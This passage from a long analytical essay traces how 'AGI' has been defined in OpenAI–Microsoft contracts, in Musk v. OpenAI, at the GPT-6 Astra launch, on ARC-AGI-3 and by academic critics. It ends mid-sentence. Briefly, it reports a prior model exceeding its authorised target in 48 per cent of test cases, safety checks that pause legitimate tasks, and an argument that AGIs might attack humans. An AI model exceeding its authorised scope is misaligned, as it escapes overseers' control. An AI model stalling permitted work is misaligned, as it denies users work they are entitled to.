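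The proposed solution is to let AGIs make contracts, own property and sue. If trade adds 3 to the value of peace for each side and an attack would end trade, peace is worth 6 and attacking a peaceful partner is worth only 5. Each side still has to believe that the other won't attack first, but once they are at peace, neither has a reason to break it. The rights are necessary because an AGI could not rely on a person's promise to pay if no court would enforce it.

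Salib and Goldstein base their argument for AGI rights on human safety, without assuming that anything is good or bad for AGIs. They note that a right not to suffer needless harm, which the law already gives some animals, would do little to prevent a conflict. Their proposal applies to only some of the systems that would meet the usual definitions of AGI, because a system that only answers questions has nothing to buy, and a courier system that faithfully pursues its employer's goals needs no contract of its own.

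Pope Leo XIV objected to such proposals when he spoke to AI scientists on 30 October 2026. According to *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development* (Catholic World News, 2026), he warned that rights or legal personhood for AI could obscure human responsibility. He also wanted people to keep oversight of decisions about life, freedom and the use of force.

The objection matters in practice. If an AGI owned property and caused an accident, a court could order it to pay, and the company that trained it might then argue that the victim had already sued the right party. Salib and Goldstein could answer that the law can hold both liable, as it often does with a company and its directors. That would work if legislators wrote the rule clearly, but AI companies would have good reason to lobby for a vaguer one.

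The pope's warning would apply even to a machine that had interests. Existing law separates legal personhood from interests. A shipping company can own property and sue although it feels nothing, and the law gives neither right to dogs, which feel a great deal. Lawmakers could therefore forbid cruelty to an AI system without giving it the right to sign contracts. They could also grant that right without believing that the system could be hurt.

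## OpenAI's definition in contracts and at a product launch, 2018 to 2026

From July 2019 until April 2026, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology depended partly on whether OpenAI had built AGI. OpenAI had written its definition of AGI for its charter, a statement of its mission, but the two companies needed one that could settle a dispute about money. They changed the terms twice and then stopped tying payments to AGI.

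### A licence for "pre-AGI" technology

About a year after publishing its charter, OpenAI needed a lot of money for computing power. In July 2019 it announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them, because building a product to sell would have changed its focus. Microsoft invested $1 billion.

*Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) explains that Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would have become void if OpenAI achieved AGI. Declaring AGI would therefore have given OpenAI sole control of the most valuable thing it could build, and Microsoft would have lost the right to sell technology it had helped pay for. But OpenAI depended on Microsoft for money and computers, so it could hardly have made that declaration lightly.

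The contract became public only in 2026, as an exhibit in a lawsuit. According to *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed*, a short news item, the 36-page agreement repeats the charter's definition almost word for word, but refers to a single "system" instead of "systems". The difference could have mattered in court, because Marcus's imagined collection of narrow programs, one for each job, might meet the charter's definition but probably not the contract's. The contract also kept the charter's ambiguous word "most".

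When OpenAI announced the deal, it instead described AGI as a system that could master more fields than any one person, each to the level of a world expert. A system that did most of the economy's work quickly and cheaply might meet the contract's definition without being a world expert in anything, while one that mastered twenty sciences might still be able to do only a small part of that work.

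### The $100 billion threshold

In December 2024 The Information reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed on a more concrete test in 2023. OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum total profits to which its earliest investors, including Microsoft, were entitled, which came to about $100 billion. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes this test as an addition to the wording about valuable work.

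There was a maximum because OpenAI's early investors had accepted a cap on their returns. In 2023 the columnist Matt Levine, whom Willison quotes, imagined OpenAI building a superintelligence, paying its investors the capped amount and saying goodbye. Under the new threshold, Microsoft could not lose its rights until OpenAI's systems were capable of generating enough profit to pay the early investors everything they were due. This took away most of OpenAI's power to end the licence by announcing a breakthrough.

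Profit is easier to measure than "most economically valuable work", but it is a poor guide to what a system can do. Suppose OpenAI had a system that could earn a profit of $10 billion a year for ten years, just enough to count as AGI under the contract. If a rival then released an equally good system at a much lower price, OpenAI's expected profit might fall to $3 billion a year, or $30 billion in total. Its system would no longer count as AGI, although its abilities had not changed.

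The profit threshold was also ambiguous. Fletcher and Khan ask whether an AI would have to create new economic value itself to "generate" the profit, or whether ordinary income from a product would count. OpenAI and Microsoft could also have disagreed about "ability". OpenAI could have cited a forecast of future profits, and Microsoft could have cited OpenAI's accounts, which showed a loss. OpenAI did not expect an annual profit until 2029.

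Fletcher and Khan argue that such a threshold can reward delay and vagueness about what the technology can do. The argument is convincing for Microsoft, which would keep its rights until AGI arrived. OpenAI had the opposite incentive, at least once it could manage without Microsoft. But a source told The Information that Microsoft would have access to whatever OpenAI developed up to 2030 in any case. If so, Microsoft would have lost less from an early declaration than it would have under the clause alone.

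### An expert panel, and then no test

In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft changed their agreement so that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had achieved AGI. The deal valued Microsoft's stake in OpenAI at about $135 billion, according to Edwards (2025), in *Expert panel will determine AGI arrival in new Microsoft-OpenAI agreement*.

The panel's verdict had commercial consequences for both companies. Until AGI, Microsoft had exclusive rights to OpenAI's intellectual property, and other companies could connect their software to OpenAI's models only through Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until the panel verified AGI or until the end of 2030, whichever came first. Verification would also change how the two companies shared revenue. OpenAI therefore stood to gain new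 ways to sell its models and more control over its methods. Microsoft would have lost its exclusivity, although as a large shareholder it would have shared in any rise in OpenAI's value.

The panel made it harder for OpenAI to declare AGI just because doing so was profitable. It did not clarify the definition, so the experts could still have disagreed about what "most" meant. As the companies described the process, the panel would have had nothing to verify until OpenAI declared AGI, so OpenAI could have put off the question indefinitely.

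In February 2026 the companies said in a joint statement that the definition and the process were unchanged. Two months later they announced new terms, which OpenAI published as *The next phase of the Microsoft OpenAI partnership* (2026). OpenAI will pay Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap. Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a revenue share. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI can sell all its products through any cloud service.

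Willison, like The Verge, concludes from the phrase about technology progress that the AGI clause is no longer in effect. Microsoft gave up its exclusive position, which it could have lost if AGI were declared, and received payments that would continue regardless of any declaration. OpenAI could now sell through Microsoft's competitors without having to convince a panel that it had achieved AGI. Neither company still had an obvious contractual reason to care whether a system was AGI. *Microsoft's AI Chief Insists He's Not Posting Thirst Traps on Main* (Dellinger, 2026) reports that by June Microsoft was trying to show that it could build superintelligence by itself.

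In April 2026, OpenAI also published principles that mention AGI far less than its charter does. The charter's promise to help a careful rival depended on the term.

### AGI in Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk helped found OpenAI in 2015 and gave it $38 million in its first years. He later sued the company over its turn towards profit, by which time he had an AI company of his own. He accused Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Greg Brockman, its president, of breaking the charitable promise on which they had founded it.

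According to Fletcher and Khan, a 2024 filing in the case claimed that GPT-4 and two of its successors were already a form of AGI. If so, Microsoft's licence for "pre-AGI" technology might not have covered these models. The claim depends on an undemanding definition, such as Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's, because GPT-4 scores only 27 per cent on Hendrycks and colleagues' scale.

In counterclaims filed in April 2025, OpenAI's lawyers also used a loose definition, describing AGI as artificial intelligence "with the ability to outperform humans" (OpenAI, 2025). This leaves out the charter's references to autonomy and work, as well as the word "most", so a chess program would meet it. However, the phrase was only a summary in the opening paragraph, where the details of the charter's definition did not matter.

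The trial began in Oakland, California, in late April 2026. Musk testified on 28 April, the day after Microsoft and OpenAI announced their new terms. He said he had not opposed a for-profit arm, provided its profits were limited and it ceased to exist once AGI was "figured out" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). On Musk's account, achieving AGI was supposed to end OpenAI's whole commercial business, not just Microsoft's licence.

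The court did not examine when that point would come. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers told jurors that "this isn't a technical case" and stopped both sides from discussing the risks of AGI in detail. The Information observed that AGI was present throughout the trial but hardly anyone discussed it directly.

On 18 May the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, and the judge accepted it the same day, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The jury therefore did not have to decide whether Microsoft had helped OpenAI to break its promise, as Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* points out. No one ruled on whether GPT-4 was AGI, either. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal, but Fortune (2026) reports that the judge thought there was substantial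 evidence for the jury's finding.

### "Welcome to the AGI era"

On 1 September 2026, in the first episode of the Sources podcast, Altman called AGI "a very poorly defined" term and an "irrelevant marketing term". According to Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, he thought AGI was "sort of" here, or at least close, but that declaring it would have no significance. He said people at OpenAI talked much more about a continuous rise towards superintelligence.

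Two days later OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, a model that can operate browsers, spreadsheets and other software much as a person does. At a briefing for reporters, Brockman conceded that AGI was a "gray, fuzzy thing", but said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman replied that the term was no longer a contractual trigger and had become a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026). He personally thought "we're there", but left readers to decide for themselves. The company was not officially calling the model AGI, according to Android Authority's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

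Altman's and Brockman's remarks conflict less than they first appear to. Both men thought that AGI had arrived or nearly had, and neither thought that saying so had any practical effect. Five months earlier, a formal declaration would have gone to the expert panel, and Microsoft could have lost its exclusive rights.

There were still commercial reasons to make the claim. OpenAI, which investors valued at more than $852 billion, was preparing to sell shares to the public. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, told Information Age that he agreed with Altman's description of the term, but that AGI was "not so meaningless to OpenAI", which needed to "achieve" it to keep raising money. Siegler thought Brockman was using AGI as a marketing term and had nothing to lose by it. Jensen Huang wrote a few days later that AGI had arrived. He also had an interest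 in the claim, because he heads Nvidia, which makes the chips that AI models run on.

Brockman did not say which definition he meant, and press reports used different ones. Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, used the charter's definition. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, used another of OpenAI's descriptions, systems that are "generally smarter than humans". Rebecca Johnson, an expert on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, criticised both in Information Age. She said the charter's definition put productivity above care and ethical judgement, and that the other description was vague. In her view, nobody could judge whether Astra was AGI without a more stable definition.

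### Two scores on one benchmark

A week after the launch, the AGI Society, which runs a conference and a journal for researchers in the field, published *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). It compares Astra with the main tests that researchers have proposed. It also points out that neither Brockman nor Huang had named a test or a threshold, and that no test is generally accepted.

Some of the best evidence comes from ARC-AGI-3, the latest of Chollet's benchmarks, in which a player has to work out the goal of an unfamiliar game without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the organisation's standard software, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes, and 99.9 per cent with software that also preserved its hidden reasoning from one request to the next. The higher score also cost less, about $19,000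 compared with $26,000.

This software affected Astra's scores more than the amount of reasoning it did. With the standard software, its scores ranged from 17.5 to 62.7 per cent, depending on the reasoning setting, but with the other software they never fell below 96.7 per cent. A model from another company showed a similar effect. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived* (2026) notes that Nvidia had recently reached 100 per cent by adding memory and tools to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, which scores about 30 per cent without them.

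Which score describes Astra therefore depends on whether the software around the model counts as part of the system. OpenAI gives only the 99.9 per cent score in its launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, and explains in a footnote that it changed two settings to match real use more closely. That is reasonable when the audience is customers, who will use the model with OpenAI's software. ARC Prize now publishes both scores, but thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard software.

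The comparison with humans depends just as much on the standard chosen. With either set of software, Astra scored higher than the average human tester, who got 48 per cent according to TechRepublic. But people can solve every one of the games, and by that standard a score of 62.7 per cent looks like a failure.

Astra also learned the games quickly. With the software that preserved its reasoning, it finished 96 per cent of levels in fewer actions than the median person who finished the same level. ARC Prize, which has tested about 500 members of the public not selected for skill at puzzles, had expected people to keep their advantage in learning speed. However, the comparison counts only actions inside the game, not Astra's training, which Chollet's formula would take into account.

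ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It called Astra's results a major milestone but declined to call the model AGI, because the games have fixed rules and clear endings, while much of life lacks them. Walsh adds that the benchmark measures one part of intelligence. He said he was confident that Astra would fail at some trivial task that an eight-year-old can do.

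### Astra against the other definitions

Astra clearly meets the least demanding definitions of AGI, but earlier models met them too. The evidence is much thinner for the more demanding ones:

| Definition or test | Evidence about Astra | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's view of generality | It does a wide range of tasks, as models did in 2023 | Met |
| Chen and colleagues' first two tiers | They judged that earlier models had reached both | Met |
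| "Emerging AGI" on Google DeepMind's grid | ChatGPT had this grade in 2023 | Met |
| ARC Prize's definition | 62.7 or 99.9 per cent on a benchmark that covers only part of it | Not shown |
| OpenAI's charter | Mixed results on office work, and no ability to do physical work by itself | Not shown |
| Hendrycks and colleagues' ten abilities | Their published totals are for GPT-4 and GPT-5 | Not scored |
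| Turing's imitation game | The AGI Society relies on results from earlier GPT models | Not tested directly |
| The coffee test | Astra has no body | Not possible without a robot |
| The Marcus–Brundage tasks | Evidence on a few of the ten | Not shown |

OpenAI could have provided better evidence on whether Astra meets its charter's definition of AGI. TechRepublic noted that the launch materials left out GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of economically valuable work. In its launch post, OpenAI reported that Astra scored 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using a computer, and 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench, which it lists under professional work. The AutomationBench score is up from the previous model's 18.1 per cent but still under half. Neither test covers physical work. Astra also fell short when Epoch AI tried it on work done by Epoch's own staff.

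The charter also requires a "highly autonomous" system. Astra can keep working while it waits for an answer to a question, and it makes reasonable assumptions if none comes, but it waits for an answer before making important decisions. OpenAI has also added safety checks that can pause or stop a task, sometimes when the work is legitimate. The version customers use is therefore less autonomous than the model could be. OpenAI advertises Astra's obedience, which does not by itself disqualify a system under the charter. In one test with difficult or impossible tasks, the previous model went beyond its authorised target 48 per cent of the time, and Astra never did.

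Astra's long-term memory is harder to judge. GPT-5 scored zero on this ability in Hendrycks and colleagues' test. An experimental feature in Codex, OpenAI's coding product, lets Astra keep notes during a long job and search earlier messages that no longer fit in the text it can process at once. Whether this feature would earn any points again depends on whether examiners test the product or the model.

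Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, proposed ten varied tasks and agreed that success at eight of them would be strong evidence of generality. The tasks include learning a new video game within hours, writing legal briefs without inventing cases, turning written mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check, writing a book good enough for a Pulitzer Prize, and making a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize. Marcus referred to these criteria in his response to Huang.

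ARC-AGI-3 is good evidence on the video games, though its games are simpler than most that people buy. There is also evidence on the proofs. Within days of the launch, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations that describe moving fluids. A more capable internal model had found the proof, and Astra had formalised and verified it. The AGI Society uses this case to warn against crediting one system with what several have done. The contract would have raised the same difficulty because it referred to a single "system". None of the results in the launch post is evidence on the Pulitzer Prize, so Astra may be capable of eight of the tasks, but OpenAI has not shown it.

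Marcus's first reaction, quoted in a forum post by gleem in *On Progress Toward AGI*, was nonetheless that Astra seemed to be a genuine advance. He also felt vindicated, because he had argued for years that AI needs explicit, symbolic models of the world, and ARC Prize had watched Astra invent an algebra-like shorthand to track the objects and rules in a game.

The consultancy Forrester went further and accepted the claim. According to its *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, Astra meets the firm's definition of "competent AGI", the lowest of its four stages. Forrester had published that definition 13 months earlier, before it saw the model. It also says that Anthropic's Claude Fable would qualify with the right software around it. OpenAI's own launch tables show Fable 5.1 scoring higher than Astra on a broad index of ability (65.7 against 61.2) and on Humanity's Last Exam,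 a test of difficult academic questions (65.0 per cent against 57.2). If breadth of ability is what makes a system AGI, it is hard to see why Astra, rather than Fable, should mark the arrival of AGI.

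## The argument that the definitions serve their developers

Well before Greg Brockman spoke of an "AGI era", critics were arguing that the leading definitions of AGI reflect the purposes of the companies that build the systems. No single critic sets out the whole argument, but together they support something like this:

1. Nothing in AI systems themselves settles which abilities count as general intelligence.
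2. Anyone who chooses the abilities is therefore expressing a view about what is valuable.
3. The most influential definitions come from companies that build these systems, sell them or raise money on them.
4. So those definitions reflect the companies' purposes.
5. Some critics add that the definitions are unfit as goals for research or as public standards.

Someone could accept the argument's claims about intelligence and values but doubt its claims about companies, so each premise needs its own evidence.

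### Intelligence as a thick concept

In 2023 researchers reported "sparks" of AGI in an early version of GPT-4. As Aguilera Briones points out, people largely agreed about what the model did but disagreed about whether it counted as general intelligence. More tests on the model would not have settled the disagreement.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues explain such disagreements with the philosophical idea of a thick concept, which both describes and evaluates something. Calling someone generous, for example, implies that they give a lot away and that this is to their credit. Similarly, people who call a kind of behaviour intelligent are partly judging it to be valuable. If one person can recite a railway timetable from memory and another can calm an angry crowd, measuring these abilities more accurately would not show which is the better sign of intelligence.

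Someone might object that science could discover what intelligence is, as chemists discovered what water is. The best-known candidate is *g*, a hidden factor that the psychologist Charles Spearman proposed to explain why people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. In 2021 José Hernández-Orallo and colleagues looked for a similar factor in machines' test results.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues reply that this kind of statistical analysis can't show that there is a single cause. Suppose children who read well also tend to be good at arithmetic. They may have a general mental ability, or they may go to better schools, or reading may help them understand the arithmetic questions. Each explanation fits the same scores. With machines, another possible explanation is that a company with more money improves its model at everything at once. Proof that some abilities had a common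 cause would be a good reason to group them together, but it would not show that they mattered more than the abilities left out.

The first premise is therefore mostly right, although the facts limit the choice. For example, nobody who knows what a pocket calculator does could sensibly call it general. Once people agree on a test, whether a system passes depends on its results.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues don't think it is a flaw for a definition to depend on values. They compare intelligence with health, another thick concept, which doctors use every day. Doctors have to decide how high a patient's blood pressure must be before they treat it, which means weighing the strokes they would prevent against the side effects of the pills. The threshold depends on values, but it isn't arbitrary, and doctors who disagree about it can still agree on a patient's reading. If a company that sold the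 pills proposed a lower threshold, doctors would be right to check its reasons carefully, though the lower threshold might still be better.

But nearly everyone wants to avoid a stroke, while people disagree about whether anybody should build machines that can do most paid work. Aguilera Briones thinks "AGI" resembles what the philosopher W. B. Gallie called an essentially contested concept. People who fully understand such a concept still disagree about how to apply it, because it combines description with approval. Aguilera Briones leaves open whether AGI meets all of Gallie's conditions, but he doesn't expect better evidence about AI systems to end the dispute. He is probably right about the general public, though smaller groups can agree on a definition for a particular purpose, as forecasters do when they write a survey question.

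### Values in technical choices

Some choices in a definition look purely technical. Morris and colleagues, for example, define AGI by what a system achieves rather than by its internal processes, because achievements are easier to test. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that this choice also affects which research gets funded, and cite a researcher who knew of no grants available in 2023 for studying consciousness in AI. This is weak evidence, since funders may have had many other reasons to avoid the subject.

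Their point about individuals is more convincing. Most benchmarks test one system working alone, much as an IQ test measures one person. Researchers could instead test systems among people and other systems, where different problems appear. Suppose a scheduling assistant always gets its user the earliest appointment at a clinic. It would do perfectly when tested alone, but if a hundred patients each used one, the assistants would compete for the same few slots.

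Values can also affect a scale meant only to provide a common vocabulary. Morris and colleagues offer their grid as a way to compare models, assess risks and measure progress. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues doubt that one scale would be best for all three. Someone worried about engineered diseases would want skill in biology to count heavily, while someone tracking overall progress might give it little weight. Morris and colleagues also object to Suleyman's money-making test because it might introduce "alignment risks", the risk that a system will pursue goals its makers did not intend. So they want a definition to encourage safe research as well as describe systems accurately.

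Measurement can favour some groups over others. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues draw on the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Mitchell Stevens, who studied how institutions put different things on a common scale. A shared scale helps large institutions to coordinate and to automate decisions. People with less power sometimes resist by arguing that nobody can measure what they care about, as villagers might if a planner put a price on their graveyard.

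These examples support the second premise, but only if "values" includes preferences such as wanting a quick, repeatable test. Morris and colleagues excluded physical tasks without explaining why, and Blili-Hamelin and colleagues find this mysterious, because physical tasks are no harder to specify than mental ones. Morris and colleagues may consider mental work more important, or they may have had language models in mind. Neither explanation involves profit. To reach a conclusion about companies, critics need evidence that commercial values in particular influenced the definitions.

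### Who wrote the definitions

Hanna and Bender (2025), in *The Myth of AGI*, connect the definitions with companies most directly. They write that definitions vary in ways that "primarily suit the economic arrangements" of those trying to build AGI, or suit the "cultural mystique" of people with fringe ideologies. Their examples include OpenAI's charter, the $100 billion profit threshold in its agreement with Microsoft, and Mark Zuckerberg's admission that he has no "one-sentence, pithy definition" of AGI. In an interview for *Should AGI Really Be the Goal of Artificial Intelligence Research?* (Hendrix, 2025), Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, similarly says that people in power use the term as a story that helps them advance technology they already wanted.

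Companies clearly have a great deal of influence over how people use the term. When OpenAI launched Astra, some press reports judged it by OpenAI's own definitions. But many similar definitions are older than these companies or come from people outside them:

| Definition | Who proposed it | Similar company definition |
|---|---|---|
| Ultraintelligent machine (1965) | I. J. Good, a mathematician | Recent uses of "superintelligence" |
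| Superintelligence (1998) | Nick Bostrom, a philosopher | Recent uses of "superintelligence" |
| Employment test (2005) | Nils Nilsson, a computer scientist | OpenAI's charter |
| Outperforming humans on "essentially all cognitive tasks" (2025) | The Future of Life Institute, which wants a ban | Google DeepMind's "most cognitive tasks" |

Nilsson proposed his test ten years before OpenAI existed. The Future of Life Institute wants to stop companies from building superintelligence, yet describes it in much the same way as they do. If people with opposite aims choose nearly the same words, the wish to make money cannot be the main reason they chose them.

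Critics could reply that a company can benefit from a definition it didn't invent by picking a convenient one and repeating it until journalists do the same. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) argues that AGI became a mainstream idea only in 2018, when OpenAI made it respectable among investors and the press. The critics' reply is plausible, but they would have to show that OpenAI preferred its definition because it was good for business.

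The charter gives that idea mixed support. The phrase "economically valuable work" would interest investors. But OpenAI was a nonprofit in 2018, and a definition that made AGI seem near would have made the charter's promise to help a careful rival harder to keep.

The phrase "reflect the companies' purposes" can also mean either that a definition describes what a company wants to build or that it misleads other people in the company's favour. OpenAI's definition appears in its mission statement, so it naturally does the first. The critics' argument requires the second, which does not follow. A bridge builder's definition of a safe bridge reflects the builder's purposes, but it could still be a good definition.

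### Belief as well as profit

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres, a philosopher, trace much of the motivation for AGI to a set of beliefs rooted in Anglo-American eugenics. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from DAIR, the research institute that Gebru founded, introduces their paper. "TESCREAL" stands for seven movements, including transhumanism, which favours using technology to enhance human beings, and longtermism, which gives great moral importance to the distant future. On this account, people pursue AGI because they expect it to bring about a utopia, and they might do so even if it never made money.

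This could explain why some people worked on AGI long before it attracted large investments. It is also a reason to examine the psychological tests that some definitions borrow. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues report that critics consider intelligence tests racist and ableist, partly because teachers' expectations and people's fear of confirming a stereotype can affect how well different groups do. This could also distort comparisons between machines and people, because if that fear lowers the average human score, a machine, which doesn't have it, can beat the average with a lower score.

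Yet people who share many of these beliefs disagree about what to do. Belsunces Gonçalves describes both Ben Goertzel and Eliezer Yudkowsky as longtermists, but Goertzel opposes regulating AGI, while Yudkowsky wants governments to stop anyone from building superintelligence. In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Ozy Brennan describes the beliefs as only loosely connected and asks whether the label is informative. It is at least of little use in explaining definitions. Transhumanism, for example, does not imply that a machine should have to match the median translator rather than the best one. If Gebru and Torres are right about the history, people have good reason to look for prejudice in a definition, but the history alone does not show that the definition is prejudiced.

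Hanna and Bender's claim covers both motives, since they think definitions suit either economic arrangements or fringe ideologies. The claim is hard to test because critics can assign almost any definition to one group or the other. It does not easily fit Nilsson's employment test, however. Nilsson was an academic who wanted a better measure of progress than Turing's game, and nothing about the test suggests a wish for profit or utopia.

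### Vagueness as an advantage

A company may also benefit from having no clear definition. In the interview with Hendrix, the artist and researcher Eryk Salvaggio says that vagueness is useful because a company can present almost any result as a step towards AGI.

Belsunces Gonçalves develops this into a theory of "deep hype". Ordinary hype about a product is usually short-lived, because customers soon find out whether it works. Deep hype is based on a promise to transform civilisation at some indefinite time, so nobody can check the promise now, and investors may believe it for many years. Belsunces Gonçalves describes nine kinds of uncertainty that help to sustain this belief. Four concern AGI itself: what it is, what people would use it for, when it will arrive and how it will make money. The other five concern its effects, such as whether it will destroy jobs or threaten human survival.

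He draws on earlier research finding that a vague technology can survive disappointment more easily than a specific one. A drug such as insulin has a definite purpose, so people would soon notice if it failed. If one use of AGI disappoints, its promoters can point to another. OpenAI raised up to $40 billion in 2025, which he calls the largest private funding round by a technology start-up, although nobody agreed on what it was trying to build.

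The theory is plausible, but one of his own comparisons counts against part of it. He names nuclear fusion as another technology that always seems just out of reach. Investors have remained interested in fusion for decades even though it has a clear goal, which is to get more useful energy out of a reactor than people put in. So a promise can last a long time without a vague definition, perhaps because people want the result badly enough to wait.

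Belsunces Gonçalves also relies on selected statements by well-known people and doesn't systematically compare vaguely defined technologies with precisely defined ones. He treats promises of abundance and warnings of extinction as part of the hype. Some people may well spread warnings to make their product sound powerful, but others sincerely want to stop the technology, and the theory gives no way to tell them apart. He also gets some history wrong. He credits Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin with coining "AGI" and describes Goertzel's politics as part of the idea's origin, but Mark Gubrud had used the term before either of them.

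OpenAI's Brockman has since said that AGI has arrived. The theory did not predict this, because a promise that nobody can check should be worth more if it stays in the future. A defender of the theory could answer that Sam Altman had already begun to talk about superintelligence instead, which moved the promise further away again. That shift fits the theory, but it would also fit a company whose systems had really improved.

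A company that wants to reassure both investors and regulators may like a vague term, but its opponents can use the same term against it. Elon Musk used a loose definition of AGI in his lawsuit against OpenAI, and his claim that GPT-4 qualified as AGI would have been much harder to make if OpenAI's charter had named a test.

### What the Microsoft agreement supports

The $100 billion threshold is the critics' best evidence that money influenced a definition. Hanna and Bender cite it, as does Belsunces Gonçalves, and nobody would propose it as an account of intelligence. But OpenAI and Microsoft had opposing interests when they negotiated it, since OpenAI stood to gain if AGI was declared early and Microsoft if it was declared late.

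The agreement limited OpenAI's freedom to declare AGI. If a definition simply served the developer that used it, OpenAI would have kept a vague test and the right to judge its own systems. The agreement better supports the claim that when money depends on a definition, the companies involved will bargain over its wording and who applies it.

Even that claim requires some guesswork about motives. Aguilera Briones notes that the public documents show the changes but not the reasons for them, so he draws conclusions only about how the companies divided authority. He also finds that OpenAI had reasons to want both an early and a late decision that it had reached AGI under its charter. Announcing AGI could help it raise money, while denying AGI could help it avoid regulation and contractual trouble. If OpenAI benefits from either answer, knowing its interests is not enough to predict which definition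 it will choose.

The public had no part in the negotiation. That is a fair complaint whichever company gained more from the result, even if neither chose a bad definition of intelligence.

### Six traps for research

Borhane Blili-Hamelin returned to the subject with a larger group in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025), which takes up the fifth premise. It describes six "traps" that make it harder for researchers to choose good goals. Salvaggio, one of the group, applies them to government policy in *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent* (2025). The examples below come from both.

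| Trap | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Illusion of consensus | People share a term and assume that they share a goal | The journalist Ezra Klein and a former White House adviser used at least five descriptions of AGI in one conversation |
| Supercharging bad science | Vague ideas make claims hard to refute | Researchers took a model's ability to link objects with their surroundings as evidence of "imagination" |
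| Presuming value-neutrality | People treat a choice about values as purely technical | Legg and Hutter's "universal intelligence" |
| Goal lottery | Luck or incentives determine which goals researchers adopt | Research teams compete for the top score on a benchmark that is a poor guide to real use |
| Generality debt | People postpone decisions because they expect a general system to solve the problem | Some experts accept higher energy use now in the hope that AGI will solve climate change |
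| Normalised exclusion | People whom the technology will affect have little say in its goals | Trade unions have little part in discussions of AGI, although it could transform work |

All six problems occur in other kinds of research, as Blili-Hamelin acknowledges in the interview with Hendrix, but the paper claims that AGI makes them worse. It gives reasons, but it doesn't compare projects that aim at AGI with similar ones that don't, so it is hard to know how much difference the term makes. Some of Hanna and Bender's examples raise the same doubt, because people can expect too much of a technology without using the word "AGI". For example, Hanna and Bender criticise the governor of California for suggesting that technology could solve traffic problems and homelessness, but he was talking about AI in general.

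The goal lottery is probably the most useful of the six for judging companies, because it can happen without anyone being dishonest. For decades, researchers neglected deep learning, the method behind today's language models, while companies invested heavily in "expert systems", which followed rules written by people. Money and fashion can likewise make one definition of AGI dominant.

Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues consider the reply that researchers should keep AGI as a goal and define it better. They admit they can't rule this out, but they still prefer to give up the goal. They want researchers to pursue many different goals, and people often like AGI because it gives the whole field a single vision. They also think the words "general" and "intelligence" now encourage exaggerated hopes and fears however carefully someone defines them.

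They suggest that if the field does need one overall aim, it should be supporting and benefiting human beings. But this aim is even vaguer than AGI, and OpenAI already says that it wants AGI to benefit all of humanity. They would answer that researchers have established methods for checking whether a technology meets the needs of particular people, such as patients or students. That is true, but those specific needs would then guide research more than the overall aim would.

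A survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) suggests that many researchers also have doubts about AGI as a goal. Salvaggio reports that 77 per cent of respondents gave priority to designing AI systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits "over the direct pursuit of AGI", while the other 23 per cent preferred the direct pursuit. Of the 475 respondents, about a fifth were students, 67 per cent gave academia as their main affiliation, and 19 per cent worked in corporate research. Just over half were in North America.

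The 77 per cent figure is less informative than it sounds because the question made respondents choose between building AGI and having an acceptable balance of risks and benefits, and someone could want both. Few researchers would want to appear indifferent to risk. The figure may also come from fewer than 475 people, because respondents could choose which topics to answer questions about, and only slightly more than 55 per cent answered those on reasoning. Company researchers, whose employers write many of the definitions, were a small part of the sample. The survey is good evidence that most of these researchers did not want AGI if its risks were unacceptable, but it doesn't show that they thought the term was useless.

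### An audit of who decides

Whether a definition is fit to be a public standard depends partly on who controls it. In June 2026, Aguilera Briones proposed a framework that first grades a definition as high, partial or low on whether people can turn it into a test, whether it requires breadth, whether it is clear about autonomy, whether it specifies the standard of comparison, and whether its meaning stays the same over time. The framework then separately examines who wrote the definition, who benefits from judgments based on it, who certifies that a system has met it, whether outsiders can check or appeal, and who can change it. Aguilera Briones does not add up the grades, because a total could make a good test controlled by an interested company look the same as a mediocre test under independent control.

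He found these arrangements for some of the best-known definitions:

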